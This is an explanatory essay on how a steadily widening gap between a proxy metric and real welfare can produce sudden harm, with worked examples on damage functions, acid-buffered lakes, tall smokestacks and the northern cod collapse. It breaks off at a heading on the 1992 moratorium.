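# How a steadily widening gap between a metric and human welfare can cause sudden harm

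## The gap, the harm and the damage function

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people, organisations or machines optimise or manage in place of what people care about. Test scores stand in for knowledge in schools, patient numbers for health in hospitals, and profit for well-being in markets. Braganza (2022) gives these examples in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* and points out that proxies are often unavoidable, because anyone who has to rank options needs a single scale. But a proxy and the thing it stands for tend to drift apart, and people can go on managing the proxy for years while the underlying condition gets worse. Sometimes the harm grows in step with the drift. In other cases, little harm seems to occur for a long time, and then a great deal occurs at once. To explain the second pattern, it helps to distinguish the size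 of the drift from the amount of harm a drift of that size does.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about such drift is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a half-joking footnote in 1975 that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy. Around 1970 the Bank had found a fairly stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. Partly because of that finding, the authorities lifted controls on bank lending in 1971. Banks then competed for deposits by offering much better interest rates, and within a couple of years the relation broke down for the broad measure of money. Similar estimates failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. The worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank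 had picked as its preferred indicator.

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularities can be real but depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected, and that a policy relying on a regularity can change those institutions. The best-known wording is broader. "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the same point to the benchmarks used to compare AI models. A benchmark is informative while scores track the underlying ability, and it becomes less so once developers train on data that contains the test items or report results selectively.

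Gaming is only part of the problem. Braganza notes that people have to construct a proxy with limited time and resources, so it leaves out outcomes that appear slowly or take a lot of resources to check. For example, journal editors can't know whether a study will replicate before they accept it. Convenience also affects which metrics people choose. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of the h-index, a citation score for scientists, whose form depended a good deal on what was easy to look up in a citation database.

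So there are good reasons to expect a gap, but Goodhart's law doesn't predict how fast it will grow or how much people will suffer as a result.

### Harm as a function of the gap

The *proxy gap*, g, is how far the real condition has drifted from what the proxy indicates, in units of that condition. If a survey estimates a fish stock at 500,000 tonnes and the true stock is 300,000, the gap is 200,000 tonnes. If a credit score indicates a 5% risk of default and the true risk is 12%, the gap is seven percentage points. *Harm*, H, is the loss people bear, such as deaths, lost income or failed services. The *damage function*, D, is the rule that gives the harm caused by a gap of a given size.

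The last term comes from climate economics. As the National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) describes it, the damage component of a climate-economic model takes in physical variables such as temperature and sea level, along with income and population, and turns them into damages in money. The same step works for a proxy gap:

H(t) = D(g(t))

Here t is time, g(t) is the size of the gap at that time, and H(t) is the harm at that time. The speed at which harm grows then follows from the chain rule of calculus:

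dH/dt = D′(g) × dg/dt

dg/dt is how fast the gap is growing, for instance in tonnes per year. D′(g) is the slope of the damage function at the present gap, which is the extra harm from one more unit of gap. Harm can therefore speed up because the gap is growing faster, because each further unit of gap now does more harm, or both.

In this example, the gap starts at zero and grows by one unit a year, so dg/dt is always 1. The table shows harm from year 8 to year 12 under three damage functions, each of which gives a harm of 50 at a gap of 10.

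| Damage function | g = 8 | g = 9 | g = 10 | g = 11 | g = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: D = 5g | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Quadratic: D = g²/2 | 32 | 40.5 | 50 | 60.5 | 72 |
| S-shaped: D = 100/(1 + exp(−2(g − 10))) | 2 | 12 | 50 | 88 | 98 |

In the S-shaped function, 100 is the maximum harm, 10 is the gap at which harm reaches half that maximum, and 2 sets the steepness. At a gap of 10, its slope is 50, compared with 5 for the linear function, so harm grows ten times as fast even though the gap grows at the same speed. At a gap of 7, the linear function gives a harm of 35 and the S-shaped function gives about 0.25, so under the S-shaped function, anyone judging by harm alone in year 7 would conclude that the gap was harmless.

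The table includes a quadratic row because climate economists have mostly used similar curves. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, describes the typical damage function as a power of the temperature rise, often the square, and calls the form simple and "arbitrary". Under such a function, harm accelerates as the gap widens but doesn't jump, because there is no *threshold*, meaning a narrow range of the gap within which harm rises steeply.

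*(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (Taleb, 2018) gives a general reason to expect an S-shape. Responses to a dose usually have a floor and a ceiling. For example, more stress does no further harm to something that is already completely broken. A smooth curve that leaves its floor gradually has to bend upwards at first, and one that approaches a ceiling has to level off. A sudden step is the limiting case of a very steep S. This makes some S-shape plausible for many kinds of harm, but the argument is as consistent with a gentle S that takes decades to climb as with a sudden step.

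How abrupt a climb in harm seems to people also depends on how fast the gap widens. In the example, harm rises from 10 to 90 while the gap widens by about 2.2 units. At one unit a year, that takes a little over two years. At a tenth of a unit a year, it would take about 22 years, and people would probably have time to respond.

A record of harm alone cannot show whether a sudden rise came from a jump in the gap or from the shape of the damage function. Suppose the damage function is linear, D = 5g, and the gap over five years is 0.4, 2.4, 10, 17.6 and 19.6. Harm is then 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98, the same as in the bottom row of the table, but this time it rises suddenly because the gap jumped. Somebody has to measure the gap to tell the two explanations apart. For the same reason, Coastal Wiki's *Ecological thresholds and regime shifts* defines a threshold by how a system responds to pressure,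 and warns against equating it with a sudden jump in a time series.

### A variable and one's exposure to it

The separation of g from D has a clear precedent in Taleb and Douady's *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012), which distinguishes a source of stress, X, from an exposure to it, Y = φ(X). For example, X might be the strength of earthquakes and Y the condition of a house. The function φ is a property of the house, and an engineer can study it without being able to forecast earthquakes. If X is the proxy gap and Y is harm, φ is the damage function. Taleb and Douady count harm as a negative number, so their fragile objects have a concave response, which bends downwards. When harm is counted as a positive number, the same response is convex and bends upwards.

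Taleb and Douady infer the bend from the fact that fragile things survive many small shocks. A coffee cup takes many small knocks. If damage were proportional to force, those knocks would have added up and broken the cup long ago. So for a cup that is still whole, one large shock must do more damage than many small ones of the same total size. In the notation used above, D(nz) > n·D(z) for a shock of size z and any n above 1, up to the point of breaking. They add that close to 8,000 earthquakes below magnitude 2 occur every day and do no harm.

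This argument is convincing for separate shocks that have no lasting effects. It applies only partly to proxy gaps, because a gap usually persists and builds up. It gives some reason to expect small gaps to do disproportionately little harm, but it does not help locate a threshold.

Separating the gap from the harm is useful when nobody knows the gap exactly. Taleb and Douady imagine a government that expects unemployment of 9% and therefore a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. If those two outcomes are equally likely, the average deficit is 312.5 billion, far above the forecast, even though average unemployment is still 9%. The S-shaped function behaves the same way below its midpoint. A gap of 9 gives a harm of 12, but a gap that is equally likely to be 8 or 10 gives an average harm of 26. Above the midpoint the effect reverses.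 A gap known to be 11 gives a harm of 88, but a gap that is equally likely to be 10 or 12 gives an average harm of 74. Under a linear function, the uncertainty would not change the average harm. *Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2022) applies this reasoning to cancer treatment, where the variable is the dose and the exposure is the patient's response.

### Is the distinction empty?

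A critic could object that the gap and the harm are the same thing. People care about welfare, so the natural measure of a proxy's failure is the welfare it misses. On that measure the gap is the harm, D(g) = g, and "sudden harm from a steady gap" is a contradiction. This usage is plausible. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the discrepancy between a metric and the intended goal itself, which puts the two on a common scale, with no separate damage function.

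The gap must be measured in the condition on which welfare depends, such as the tonnes of fish or the share of borrowers who will default. Climate economists already work this way. Rising (2024) sets out a chain that runs from a hazard such as a heat wave, through physical effects such as lower labour productivity and heat deaths, to losses of welfare and finally to damages in money. Temperature matters because of the damage it causes, but the two are still separate quantities, one measured in degrees and the other in dollars. Taleb makes a similar demand in medicine, where the dose can be a pressure or a temperature and the response must be just as definite, such as a change in life expectancy.

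Defining the condition separately from the harm often lets people measure it before the harm arrives. The remedies also differ, since a better survey narrows the gap, while a stronger house changes the damage function without affecting the earthquakes. The damage function doesn't just reflect people's preferences, since, as Taleb and Douady observe, a coffee cup has none and still breaks.

The critic is still right that the shape of a damage function depends on the scale chosen for the gap. Acidity, for example, can be expressed as pH or as the concentration of hydrogen ions, and because pH is logarithmic, a steady fall in pH is exponential growth in concentration. Switching scales changes both dg/dt and D′(g), but the changes cancel, so the speed of harm stays the same while its division between the two factors shifts. The critic's proposal is the extreme case, in which harm itself is the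 scale. So "the gap grew steadily and the damage function was steep" is a definite claim only after somebody has named the condition and its unit, preferably before looking at the harm.

### Three sources of abruptness

Steady pressure can turn into sudden harm in at least three ways:

- **A steep damage function.** Harm rises quickly over a narrow range of the gap, and falls again along the same curve if the gap closes.
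- **A buffer that empties.** A finite stock absorbs the effects of the gap until it runs out, and harm then appears even if the gap has not widened for years.
- **A stable state that disappears.** At a tipping point the state in which the system had been resting ceases to exist, and the system moves to a different one, however small the last increase in pressure was.

The formula H = D(g) fully describes the harm from a steep damage function, because that harm depends only on the current gap. If the gap in the worked example falls from 12 back to 8, harm falls from 98 back to 2. Walker and Meyers (2004) use the change between ice and water to illustrate a sharp shift with no alternative stable states. The formula as it stands does not cover emptying buffers or disappearing states, because the harm they cause also depends on what happened earlier.

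A small model shows how this comes about when a stable state disappears. It is from Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, and one of its uses is for shallow lakes that turn from clear to murky as nutrients wash in:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x), with f(x) = xᵖ/(xᵖ + hᵖ)

Here x is the amount of nutrients held in floating algae, which cloud the water, and a is the inflow of nutrients. The lake loses nutrients at rate b, and r is the strength of recycling within the lake. The function f switches the recycling on when x is around h, and a larger p makes the switch sharper. With b, r and h set to 1 and p set to 8, the lake stays fairly clear as the inflow rises slowly from zero, until a reaches about 0.66. The clear state then disappears, and x climbs from about 0.77 to about 1.64. Lowering the inflow to 0.6 does not bring the clear water back, because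 the inflow has to fall below about 0.39. Ecologists call this hysteresis, meaning that undoing the last increase in pressure does not restore the earlier state. At any inflow between the two limits, the lake can be in either state. With a = 0.5, x settles at about 0.50 if the lake has stayed clear and at about 1.45 if it has already tipped.

Scheffer and colleagues report the same pattern in Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands. Its underwater plants disappeared as phosphorus rose, and they returned only after phosphorus had fallen well below the concentration at which they had disappeared. Scheffer and colleagues also acknowledge that alternative stable states have been easier to demonstrate in models than in nature.

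Here too, the shape of the damage function depends on the units chosen for the gap. If the gap is the nutrient inflow that a manager's proxy misses, the same gap can occur with clear or murky water. If the gap is instead measured in the murkiness of the water, it jumps when the lake tips, and the damage function need not be steep.

When there is a buffer, the history that matters is the running total of past gaps. Suppose two households each spend 500 a month more than they earn. One has savings and has not yet gone without anything. The other spent its last savings in the spring and is behind on the rent. They differ in how much earlier shortfalls have already used up. The damage function therefore needs a second input, H(t) = D(g(t), s(t)), where s is what remains of the stock or, for the lake, which of its two states it is in. The current shortfall shows how fast the savings are shrinking,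 but working out how long they will last also requires knowing the balance.

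## Tall smokestacks and acidified lakes

Coal contains sulphur, so power plants that burn it release sulphur dioxide. Breathing the gas can cause or worsen bronchitis and asthma. Winds also carry it away, and on the way it turns into sulphuric acid, which reaches the ground in rain, snow and dry particles. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 dealt mainly with the danger of breathing the gas. It required national limits on the concentration of sulphur dioxide and other pollutants in outdoor air. According to GAO's *Air Quality* (2011), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, officials use local monitors at ground level to judge compliance.

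A low reading at those monitors was a proxy for sulphur pollution being under control, but it did not measure the acid that fell on lakes and forests downwind. The proxy gap is this unmeasured acid load, in grams per square metre per year.

### Meeting the standard with taller stacks

A plant could lower the readings by burning cleaner coal or by installing scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. It could also build a taller smokestack. Winds are generally faster higher up, so the gas spreads over a wider area and less of it comes down near the plant, but the plant emits as much as before.

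Dunlap's mid-1970s paper *Control of Ambient Sulfur Dioxide Concentrations with Tall Stacks* described the plans of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. TVA's Kingston plant had nine stacks of 250 or 300 feet. TVA estimated that the plant would have to cut its emissions temporarily on 55 days a year to keep ground-level sulfur dioxide concentrations down. With two 1,000-foot stacks, TVA expected that the plant would not need to make these cuts.

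TVA added a third generating unit with an 800-foot stack to its Paradise plant in 1969, which raised capacity by 82%, and started cutting output in unfavourable weather. Monitors had recorded eight 24-hour readings above the level of the national standard in the previous six years, but recorded none in the next four and a half. The proxy therefore improved while the plant's capacity to burn coal grew. Dunlap accepted that such methods worked near the plant at relatively low cost, but noted that over time they hardly reduced the total amount of pollution.

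According to GAO, the United States had 2 smokestacks above 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. At the end of 2010, 172 coal plants were operating 284 stacks of at least 500 feet, 14 of which were 1,000 feet or taller. About a third of the 284 stood in five states along the Ohio River Valley.

The 1970 Act did not directly address stack height. *Good Engineering Practice and the Tall Stack Rules*, a 1989 law review note, recounts that in 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved a Georgia plan that let plants raise their stacks indefinitely instead of cutting emissions. An environmental group sued, and in 1974 a federal appeals court ruled that states had to rely mainly on cutting emissions, unless that was infeasible.

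Congress largely adopted the court's position in 1977, in section 123 of the amended Act. The section limits how much of a stack's height counts when a state sets a plant's emission limit, though it doesn't cap the height itself. A plant gets credit for the height it needs to keep nearby buildings or terrain from dragging its smoke to the ground. For newer stacks, the usual formula is the height of the nearby building plus one and a half times its height or width, whichever is smaller. If that gives 600 feet and the company builds to 800, the state has to set the limit as if the stack were 600 feet tall. This removed a reason to build higher, but the standard itself still referred to concentrations near the ground.

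Canada had an even taller smokestack, the 380-metre "superstack" at the Sudbury smelter in Ontario. The textbook chapter *Acidification* reports that less than 1% of its sulphur dioxide lands within 40 kilometres. When a strike closed the smelter for seven months in 1979, the local rain had an average pH of 4.49, compared with 4.52 over the seven months before. (A lower pH means more acid, and a drop of one point means ten times as much.) Because the rain was about as acidic with the smelter closed, someone measuring it nearby would have had little reason to blame the smelter.

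### Acid-neutralising capacity

Many lakes received acid for decades before their water changed much. Acid-neutralising capacity, or ANC, measures how much strong acid a litre of water can neutralise. The unit is the microequivalent per litre (µeq/L), which counts electric charges, so one unit of acid cancels one unit of capacity. Futter, Valinia and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term trends in water chemistry of acid-sensitive Swedish lakes show slow recovery*, give a common way to calculate it:

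ANC = [Ca²⁺] + [Mg²⁺] + [K⁺] + [Na⁺] − [SO₄²⁻] − [NO₃⁻] − [Cl⁻]

The four positive terms are base cations, mostly from weathered rock, and the three negative terms come from strong acids. In a clear, near-neutral lake, most of the capacity is bicarbonate, HCO₃⁻. A hydrogen ion from the acid combines with bicarbonate to form water and carbon dioxide. Kramer, Andren and colleagues describe this in *Streams and Lakes* as a titration in which sulphate replaces bicarbonate.

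If the amount of dissolved carbon dioxide stays constant, the chemical equilibrium fixes the product of hydrogen ions and bicarbonate. It follows that

pH = constant + log₁₀[HCO₃⁻]

A fall in bicarbonate from 200 to 100 µeq/L therefore lowers the pH by only 0.3, while a further fall to 10 lowers it by a whole point. The concentration of hydrogen ions doubles in the first step and rises tenfold in the second, so the difference isn't just an effect of the logarithmic scale. Once the bicarbonate has gone, the pH keeps falling quickly until other reactions, such as those involving aluminium, begin to absorb acid.

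The surrounding soil provides most of a lake's buffer against acid, and the bicarbonate in the water provides only a small part. Most of the water in a lake has first passed through this soil, where hydrogen ions replace calcium and magnesium on the soil particles. The supply of calcium and magnesium can last for decades, and weathering rock replenishes it. Limestone does this quickly and granite hardly at all, so the lakes most at risk are surrounded by thin soils over granite and similar rock.

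### How a buffer turns a steady gap into a jump

Suppose the gap starts at zero and grows by 1 unit a year. Natural repair absorbs up to 2 units a year, and a buffer absorbs the excess until it has taken in 50 units. After that, each unit of excess does one unit of harm. The gap exceeds repair after year 2, so the excess in year t is t − 2, and the buffer has absorbed a total of (t − 2)²/2. This total reaches 50 in year 12, when harm jumps from 0 to 10 units a year. A buffer of 100 units lasts until about year 16, when harm jumps to about 14 units a year.

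| Year | Gap | Left in a buffer of 50 | Harm per year | Left in a buffer of 100 | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 37.5 | 0 | 87.5 | 0 |
| 11 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 59.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| 17 | 17 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

More generally, if the gap grows by k a year, repair absorbs r a year and the buffer holds B, then

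time until the buffer is empty = r/k + √(2B/k)

size of the jump = √(2kB)

A larger buffer thus delays the harm and makes the jump bigger. The buffer is still worth having, because without it harm would begin in year 2 and reach the same 10 units a year by year 12. A buffer of 50 therefore prevents 50 units of harm. But it also removes the ten years of slowly rising harm that might have persuaded people to act. Even someone who measured the buffer could be reassured for too long, because in year 7, halfway through the draining, three-quarters of it is left.

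A larger buffer causes a larger jump in harm only if the gap keeps growing. If the gap stops growing at 5 units in year 5, the buffer of 50 runs out shortly after year 20, and harm jumps from 0 to 3 a year although the gap has not changed for 15 years. A buffer of 100 would last until almost year 37, and the jump would still be 3.

*Chemical Time Bombs* (Stigliani, 1991) describes the same pattern for pollutants in soil. In the simplest version, an effect begins when the stress Y reaches 1/V, where V is the soil's vulnerability. Rising stress or rising vulnerability can trigger the effect, and acid raises both because it uses up the soil's ability to resist more acid. This formula treats harm as all or nothing, so it does not show how a larger buffer affects the size of the jump.

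### Big Moose Lake

Big Moose Lake, in the Adirondack Mountains of New York, seems to have followed this course. Stigliani (1988), in *Changes in Valued "Capacities" of Soils and Sediments*, compared estimates of sulphur emissions upwind with a history of the lake's pH that other researchers had inferred from algal remains in its sediment. The emissions began around 1880 and peaked around 1920. The pH hardly changed from 1760 until about 1950, then fell by more than one point in 30 years. Smallmouth bass, whitefish and longnose suckers disappeared first, and the more resistant lake trout followed in the late 1960s.

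Stigliani estimates that about 50 grams of sulphur per square metre fell on the surrounding land between 1880 and 1950, apparently enough to exhaust the soil's buffer. The figure is rough, since it assumes a constant rate of deposition from 1920 on. Still, the lake broke down 30 years after emissions had peaked, and that delay is hard to explain without a buffer. The example where the gap stops growing shows a similar delay. Stigliani's *The Story of Big Moose Lake* calls the breakdown a tipping point, but a buffer running out can explain it without a second stable state.

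Thirty years was fast compared with the 70 years of pollution that came before and with the political response. Congress didn't order emission cuts aimed specifically at acid rain until 1990.

Tall stacks probably added to the decline in pH, but they can't have started it, because the pH was already falling about 20 years before power companies began to build them in large numbers. The experts GAO consulted generally agreed that tall stacks spread pollutants further, but they had difficulty separating the effect of height from the effects of weather and total emissions.

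Not every lake had such a sharp break. *A novel ecological state at Bear Pond* reconstructs the pH of another Adirondack lake. It fell erratically from 6.4 in the 1860s to 5.7–5.9 in the 1930s and 4.9–5.4 by 1995–2010. This pattern could occur if a lake's buffer refilled unevenly or covered only part of the surrounding land, but it could also occur if the lake had little buffer to begin with.

### Acidifying whole lakes on purpose

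Acid's effects on a lake are hard to separate from those of other changes in historical records, so researchers added sulphuric acid to entire lakes and observed which organisms died. *Comparisons between experimentally- and atmospherically-acidified lakes during stress and recovery* (Schindler, Frost and colleagues, 1990) compares three of these experiments, in Lake 223 and Lake 302 South in north-western Ontario and Little Rock Lake in Wisconsin. The researchers gradually lowered the lakes' pH from between 6.1 and 6.8 to between 4.7 and 5.1.

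Lake 223 is the best known. The researchers observed it for two years before they began adding acid in 1976. Haines's *Fish Population Trends in Response to Surface Water Acidification* gives its pH as 6.49 in 1976, 5.64 in 1979, 5.59 in 1980 and 5.16 in 1981. The researchers held the pH at about 5.0 to 5.1 until 1983 and then let it rise. David Schindler and others published the main results in *Science* in 1985. Their paper, *Long-term ecosystem stress*, gives a somewhat higher starting pH of 6.8.

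| pH | What failed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 5.6 | Several large bottom-dwelling crustaceans disappeared from Lakes 223 and 302 South | Schindler and colleagues |
| Up to 5.8 | Lake 223 lost opossum shrimp and fathead minnows, key foods of its lake trout | *Long-term ecosystem stress* |
| Below 5.6 | Crayfish in Lake 223 failed to reproduce and died out | *Acidification* |
| 5.4 | Lake trout in Lake 223 began to fail to reproduce | *Acidification* |
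| 5.1 | White suckers in Lake 223 began to fail to reproduce | *Acidification* |
| 5.0 | Key fish species had stopped reproducing in all three lakes, except yellow perch in Little Rock Lake | Schindler and colleagues |

The sources differ by a few tenths of a pH point on some species. For example, the 1985 paper reports that no fish reproduced below pH 5.4, while the textbook chapter gives 5.1 as the pH at which the white sucker failed. In all the sources, the losses began well before the water became acid enough to stop the trout from breeding.

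Each species failed within a fairly narrow range of pH, but these ranges were spread over about a whole point, so the damage function is steep for a single species and looks more like a staircase for the whole lake. The damage also depends on what one counts. Schindler's *ELA- Ancient History and Early Experiments* lists 218 species in the groups surveyed before acidification and 144 to 147 at pH 5.0 to 5.1, a loss of about a third. Only 5 of the 78 species of open-water algae were lost, but all three large bottom-dwelling crustaceans disappeared. Contrary to what the researchers had expected, the lake's plant production, rate of decay and nutrient concentrations did not fall. Those measures alone would have shown no harm, even though the lake had become much worse for anglers.

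An angler might also have noticed the damage late, because the adult trout survived after they had stopped breeding, though they grew thin as their prey vanished. The 1985 paper estimated from the natural death rates of the longest-lived fish that the lake would be fishless within about a decade. The adults were in effect a second buffer, and anyone who judged the lake by whether it still held big trout would have missed that young trout were no longer replacing them.

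The researchers poured acid directly into the water, bypassing the soil, so these experiments show how lake life responds to acidity but not how long a catchment can hold acid back. Haines also warns that the results are hard to apply to lakes under acid rain, because the method may leave out some of the aluminium that acid washes out of soils, which is toxic to fish. Schindler and colleagues are more confident. They found that lakes under polluted air in eastern Ontario had changed in most of the same ways.

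Surveys of wild lakes also suggest that fish populations fail over a limited range of pH. In a sample of 289 Adirondack waters that Haines cites, fish were absent from 6 of the 163 with a pH above 6 (about 4%), 5 of the 93 between pH 5 and 6 (about 5%), and 13 of the 33 below pH 5 (39%). Some of these lakes may never have had fish. An older comparison gives stronger evidence that lakes lost fish. Of 40 Adirondack lakes first surveyed in the 1930s, 17 had apparently lost their fish by 1975.

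### Lakes that resisted acid and lakes that were always acid

The buffer arithmetic assumes that repair stays at 2 units a year, but Schindler and colleagues found that the experimental lakes made more alkalinity as the acid increased. Bacteria in the lakes turned sulphate and nitrate into other compounds, which uses up acid.

If repair absorbs 2 units a year plus a quarter of the gap, the buffer of 50 empties in about year 14 instead of year 12, and the jump is about 8.7 instead of 10. Stronger repair of this kind and a larger buffer both delay the harm, but the repair makes the jump smaller while the buffer makes it bigger. In the three experiments, this kind of repair slowed acidification, but the researchers could still overwhelm it by adding more acid.

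A lake can also have a low pH without being polluted. The *Acidification* chapter cites an American survey in which 1,180 of 28,300 lakes were acidic. The survey attributed 75% of these to acid from the air, 22% to organic acids from bogs and 3% to drainage from mines. Two lakes in Nova Scotia lie a kilometre apart, but one has a pH of 5.3 and the other, which receives brown water from a bog, has a pH of 4.5. Counting every acidic lake as damaged would considerably overstate the harm. Sweden therefore classes a lake as acidified if its pH has fallen by more than 0.4 from its estimated level in 1860.

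### Slow recovery

After the pollution stops, the buffer has to refill. In the worked example, harm ends as soon as the gap falls to 2, but the buffer is still empty, so any new rise in the gap does harm immediately. Even with no gap, a buffer of 50 would take 25 years to refill at 2 units a year. *Acid rain is leaving the Adirondacks* (Adirondack Daily Enterprise, 2021) reports that some places there have used up their neutralising capacity and are now more sensitive than they were at the start.

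Futter and colleagues followed 36 acid-sensitive Swedish lakes from 1987 to 2012. Average sulphate fell from 150 to 50 µeq/L, and average pH rose by about half a unit. Alkalinity barely increased, partly because the supply of base cations from the soil was also falling. Organic acids rose too, so some of these lakes may never return to their earlier chemistry.

The fish in Lake 223 started breeding again at about the same pH at which they had stopped, which is evidence against hysteresis in their response to acidity, at least over the few years the experiment lasted. But the food web did not fully recover. IISD-ELA, which runs the Ontario research site, reports that the lake trout population was later less than half its earlier size. The opossum shrimp had not fully recovered either, and researchers eventually reintroduced them to see whether the trout would recover too. So a lake can stay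 different after its chemistry recovers, because a species that has died out there can return only if some survive nearby or people reintroduce it.

### Critical loads

A critical load is the largest amount of a pollutant that, as far as anyone knows, an ecosystem can receive over the long term without significant harm. Unlike the 1970 standard, it is based on the place where the acid lands.

To set one for a lake, scientists first choose an organism to protect, often a fish. They then use its damage function to find the lowest ANC at which it does well. Finally, they work out how much acid the lake can receive each year without its ANC falling below that level. In a simple version,

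critical load = Q × (BC − ANC limit)

where BC is the concentration of base cations that weathering can supply indefinitely and Q is the yearly flow of water from the land. For example, with 80 µeq/L of base cations, a limit of 20 µeq/L and 500 litres of water per square metre a year, the critical load is 30,000 microequivalents per square metre a year. If all the acid is sulphuric, that is about half a gram of sulphur.

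This rule deliberately ignores the stock in the soil. In the worked example, the critical load is the 2 units a year that repair can absorb, so the gap exceeds it from year 2, ten years before the buffer of 50 runs out. A regulator who used the rule would have a warning the whole time the lake appeared healthy, but could not tell from it when the damage would come. Two lakes with the same rate of weathering have the same critical load, even if the buffer in one lake's soil will last five years and the buffer in the other's will last fifty.

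The result also depends heavily on the chosen limit. Many European countries have proposed a minimum ANC of 20 µeq/L. Futter and colleagues point out that this value comes from studies of Norwegian streams with little organic acid. In Swedish waters, biological damage can occur at much higher values. The choice of organism matters just as much. A limit just strict enough for lake trout to breed in Lake 223 would not have saved the shrimp and minnows that the trout ate.

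## The collapse of the northern cod

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, where people have fished them since about 1481 (Harris, 1990, *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*). In the century before 1950, the catch was about 250,000 tonnes a year. Foreign trawlers then pushed it to a peak of about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, but in 1978 it was below 140,000 tonnes.

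Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast in 1977 and set out to rebuild the stock. As Emery recounts in *The Northern Cod Crisis* (1992), a background paper for the Canadian Parliament, the quota rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984. A government task force expected Canada's share alone to reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987. Instead the quota stopped rising, and in July 1992 the government closed the fishery.

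Managers aimed to take a fixed share each year, about 16% of the fish large enough to catch. To do this, they needed to know roughly how many of these fish there were. If their estimate was 50% too high, a quota meant to take 16% of them would take 24%.

### Catch rates as a proxy for abundance

Nobody can count cod directly. One common proxy is catch per unit of effort, which is the amount of fish caught divided by the amount of fishing, for instance tonnes per hour of trawling. The simplest assumption is

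catch rate = q × N

where N is the size of the stock and q, the catchability, is the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. As long as q stays constant, the catch rate halves when the stock halves. The proxy gap is the difference, in tonnes, between the stock that the catch rate indicates and the real one.

q did not stay constant for commercial boats. Skippers look for the places with the most fish, and over the years they got better boats, nets and echo sounders. Harris's review panel warned in 1990 that heavy investment in boats can lead people to underestimate the effort behind a catch and so overestimate how many fish there are.

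Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) report in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* that about 450,000 tonnes of cod appeared in the southern part of the stock's range in the early 1990s, packed much more densely than in the 1980s. The main fisheries were also in the south, where catch rates rose while the stock as a whole declined.

Hutchings (1996), in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, sorted tows that research vessels made at randomly chosen places from 1981 to 1992 by how much cod they brought up. The share with less than 100 kilograms rose gradually from 76% to 97%, and the share with 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22% to 2%. But the share with more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5% until 1992, when it dropped to zero. Hutchings suggests that a small, constant number of dense groups drew in fish from the thinner areas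 around them. A trawler that fished only the dense groups could keep filling its nets almost until the collapse, while each full net took a larger share of the remaining fish.

### Hyperstability

Fisheries scientists use the word hyperstability for a catch rate that falls more slowly than the stock. A simple formula for it is

catch rate = q × Nᵇ, with b below 1

When b = 1, the catch rate is proportional to the stock. When b = 0.3, an 80% fall in the stock reduces the catch rate by only 38%, because 0.2 to the power 0.3 is about 0.62. The table follows a stock that starts at 1,000 units. The second column gives the stock a manager would infer by wrongly assuming that b = 1.

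| Real stock | Stock inferred from the catch rate | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 800 | 935 | 135 |
| 600 | 858 | 258 |
| 400 | 760 | 360 |
| 200 | 617 | 417 |

The gap widens more slowly as the stock shrinks, by 135 units over the first 200 units of decline and by only 57 over the last 200. But the effect on the fish gets worse. A manager who sets the quota at 16% of the inferred stock will allow a catch of 160 at the start and about 99 at the end. The second quota is almost half of the remaining fish, even though it looks cautious.

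If b is between 0 and 1, the catch rate still falls somewhat as the stock shrinks. Rose and colleagues found that it rose in the south while the stock shrank. This can happen only if q increases, for example through better equipment, or if b is negative because the fish in the remaining groups are packed more tightly than before.

Some catch rates were less misleading. Hutchings and Ferguson (2000), in *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*, studied small boats fishing near the coast with fixed gear. Fishermen reported that catch rates fell by 40% in traps and 75% in gillnets between 1980 and 1991, even though they were using finer mesh, larger traps and longer soak times. If the stock fell by 80% over the same years, b was about 0.3 for traps and 0.9 for gillnets, so the gillnet catch rate was a fairly good proxy for the stock. Inshore fishermen had been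 questioning the official view of the stock since the mid-1980s.

*Considerations on the Demise or Otherwise of Northern Cod* (Winters and Brattey, 1998), a response to an earlier analysis of fishermen's logbooks, disputes that inshore catches showed a long decline. In its revised version of the logbook data, trap catch rates rose from 1986 to 1991, while gillnet catch rates fell slightly until 1990 and sharply in 1991. However, the early logbook data are limited, covering only 3 of the 10 areas in 1985.

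It is also unclear how much of the official overestimate came from commercial catch rates. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, notes that not all the supposed lessons of the collapse have been checked against the data. By 1989 scientists had become less confident in the commercial figures because the fleet's technology had changed. The research survey may have misled them too. Their 1991 assessment, which relied on the survey, showed a roughly stable stock since 1985, while a later model by other researchers showed a fall of about 75% over the same period. For both the survey catches and that model to be right, the survey trawls must have become about three times as good at catching cod between 1987 and 1991. Winters and Brattey find this hard to believe, since the survey used standard gear and strict procedures. The cod may more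 plausibly have become easier to catch by crowding together, but nobody has established that this could account for a threefold change.

### The 1992 moratorium

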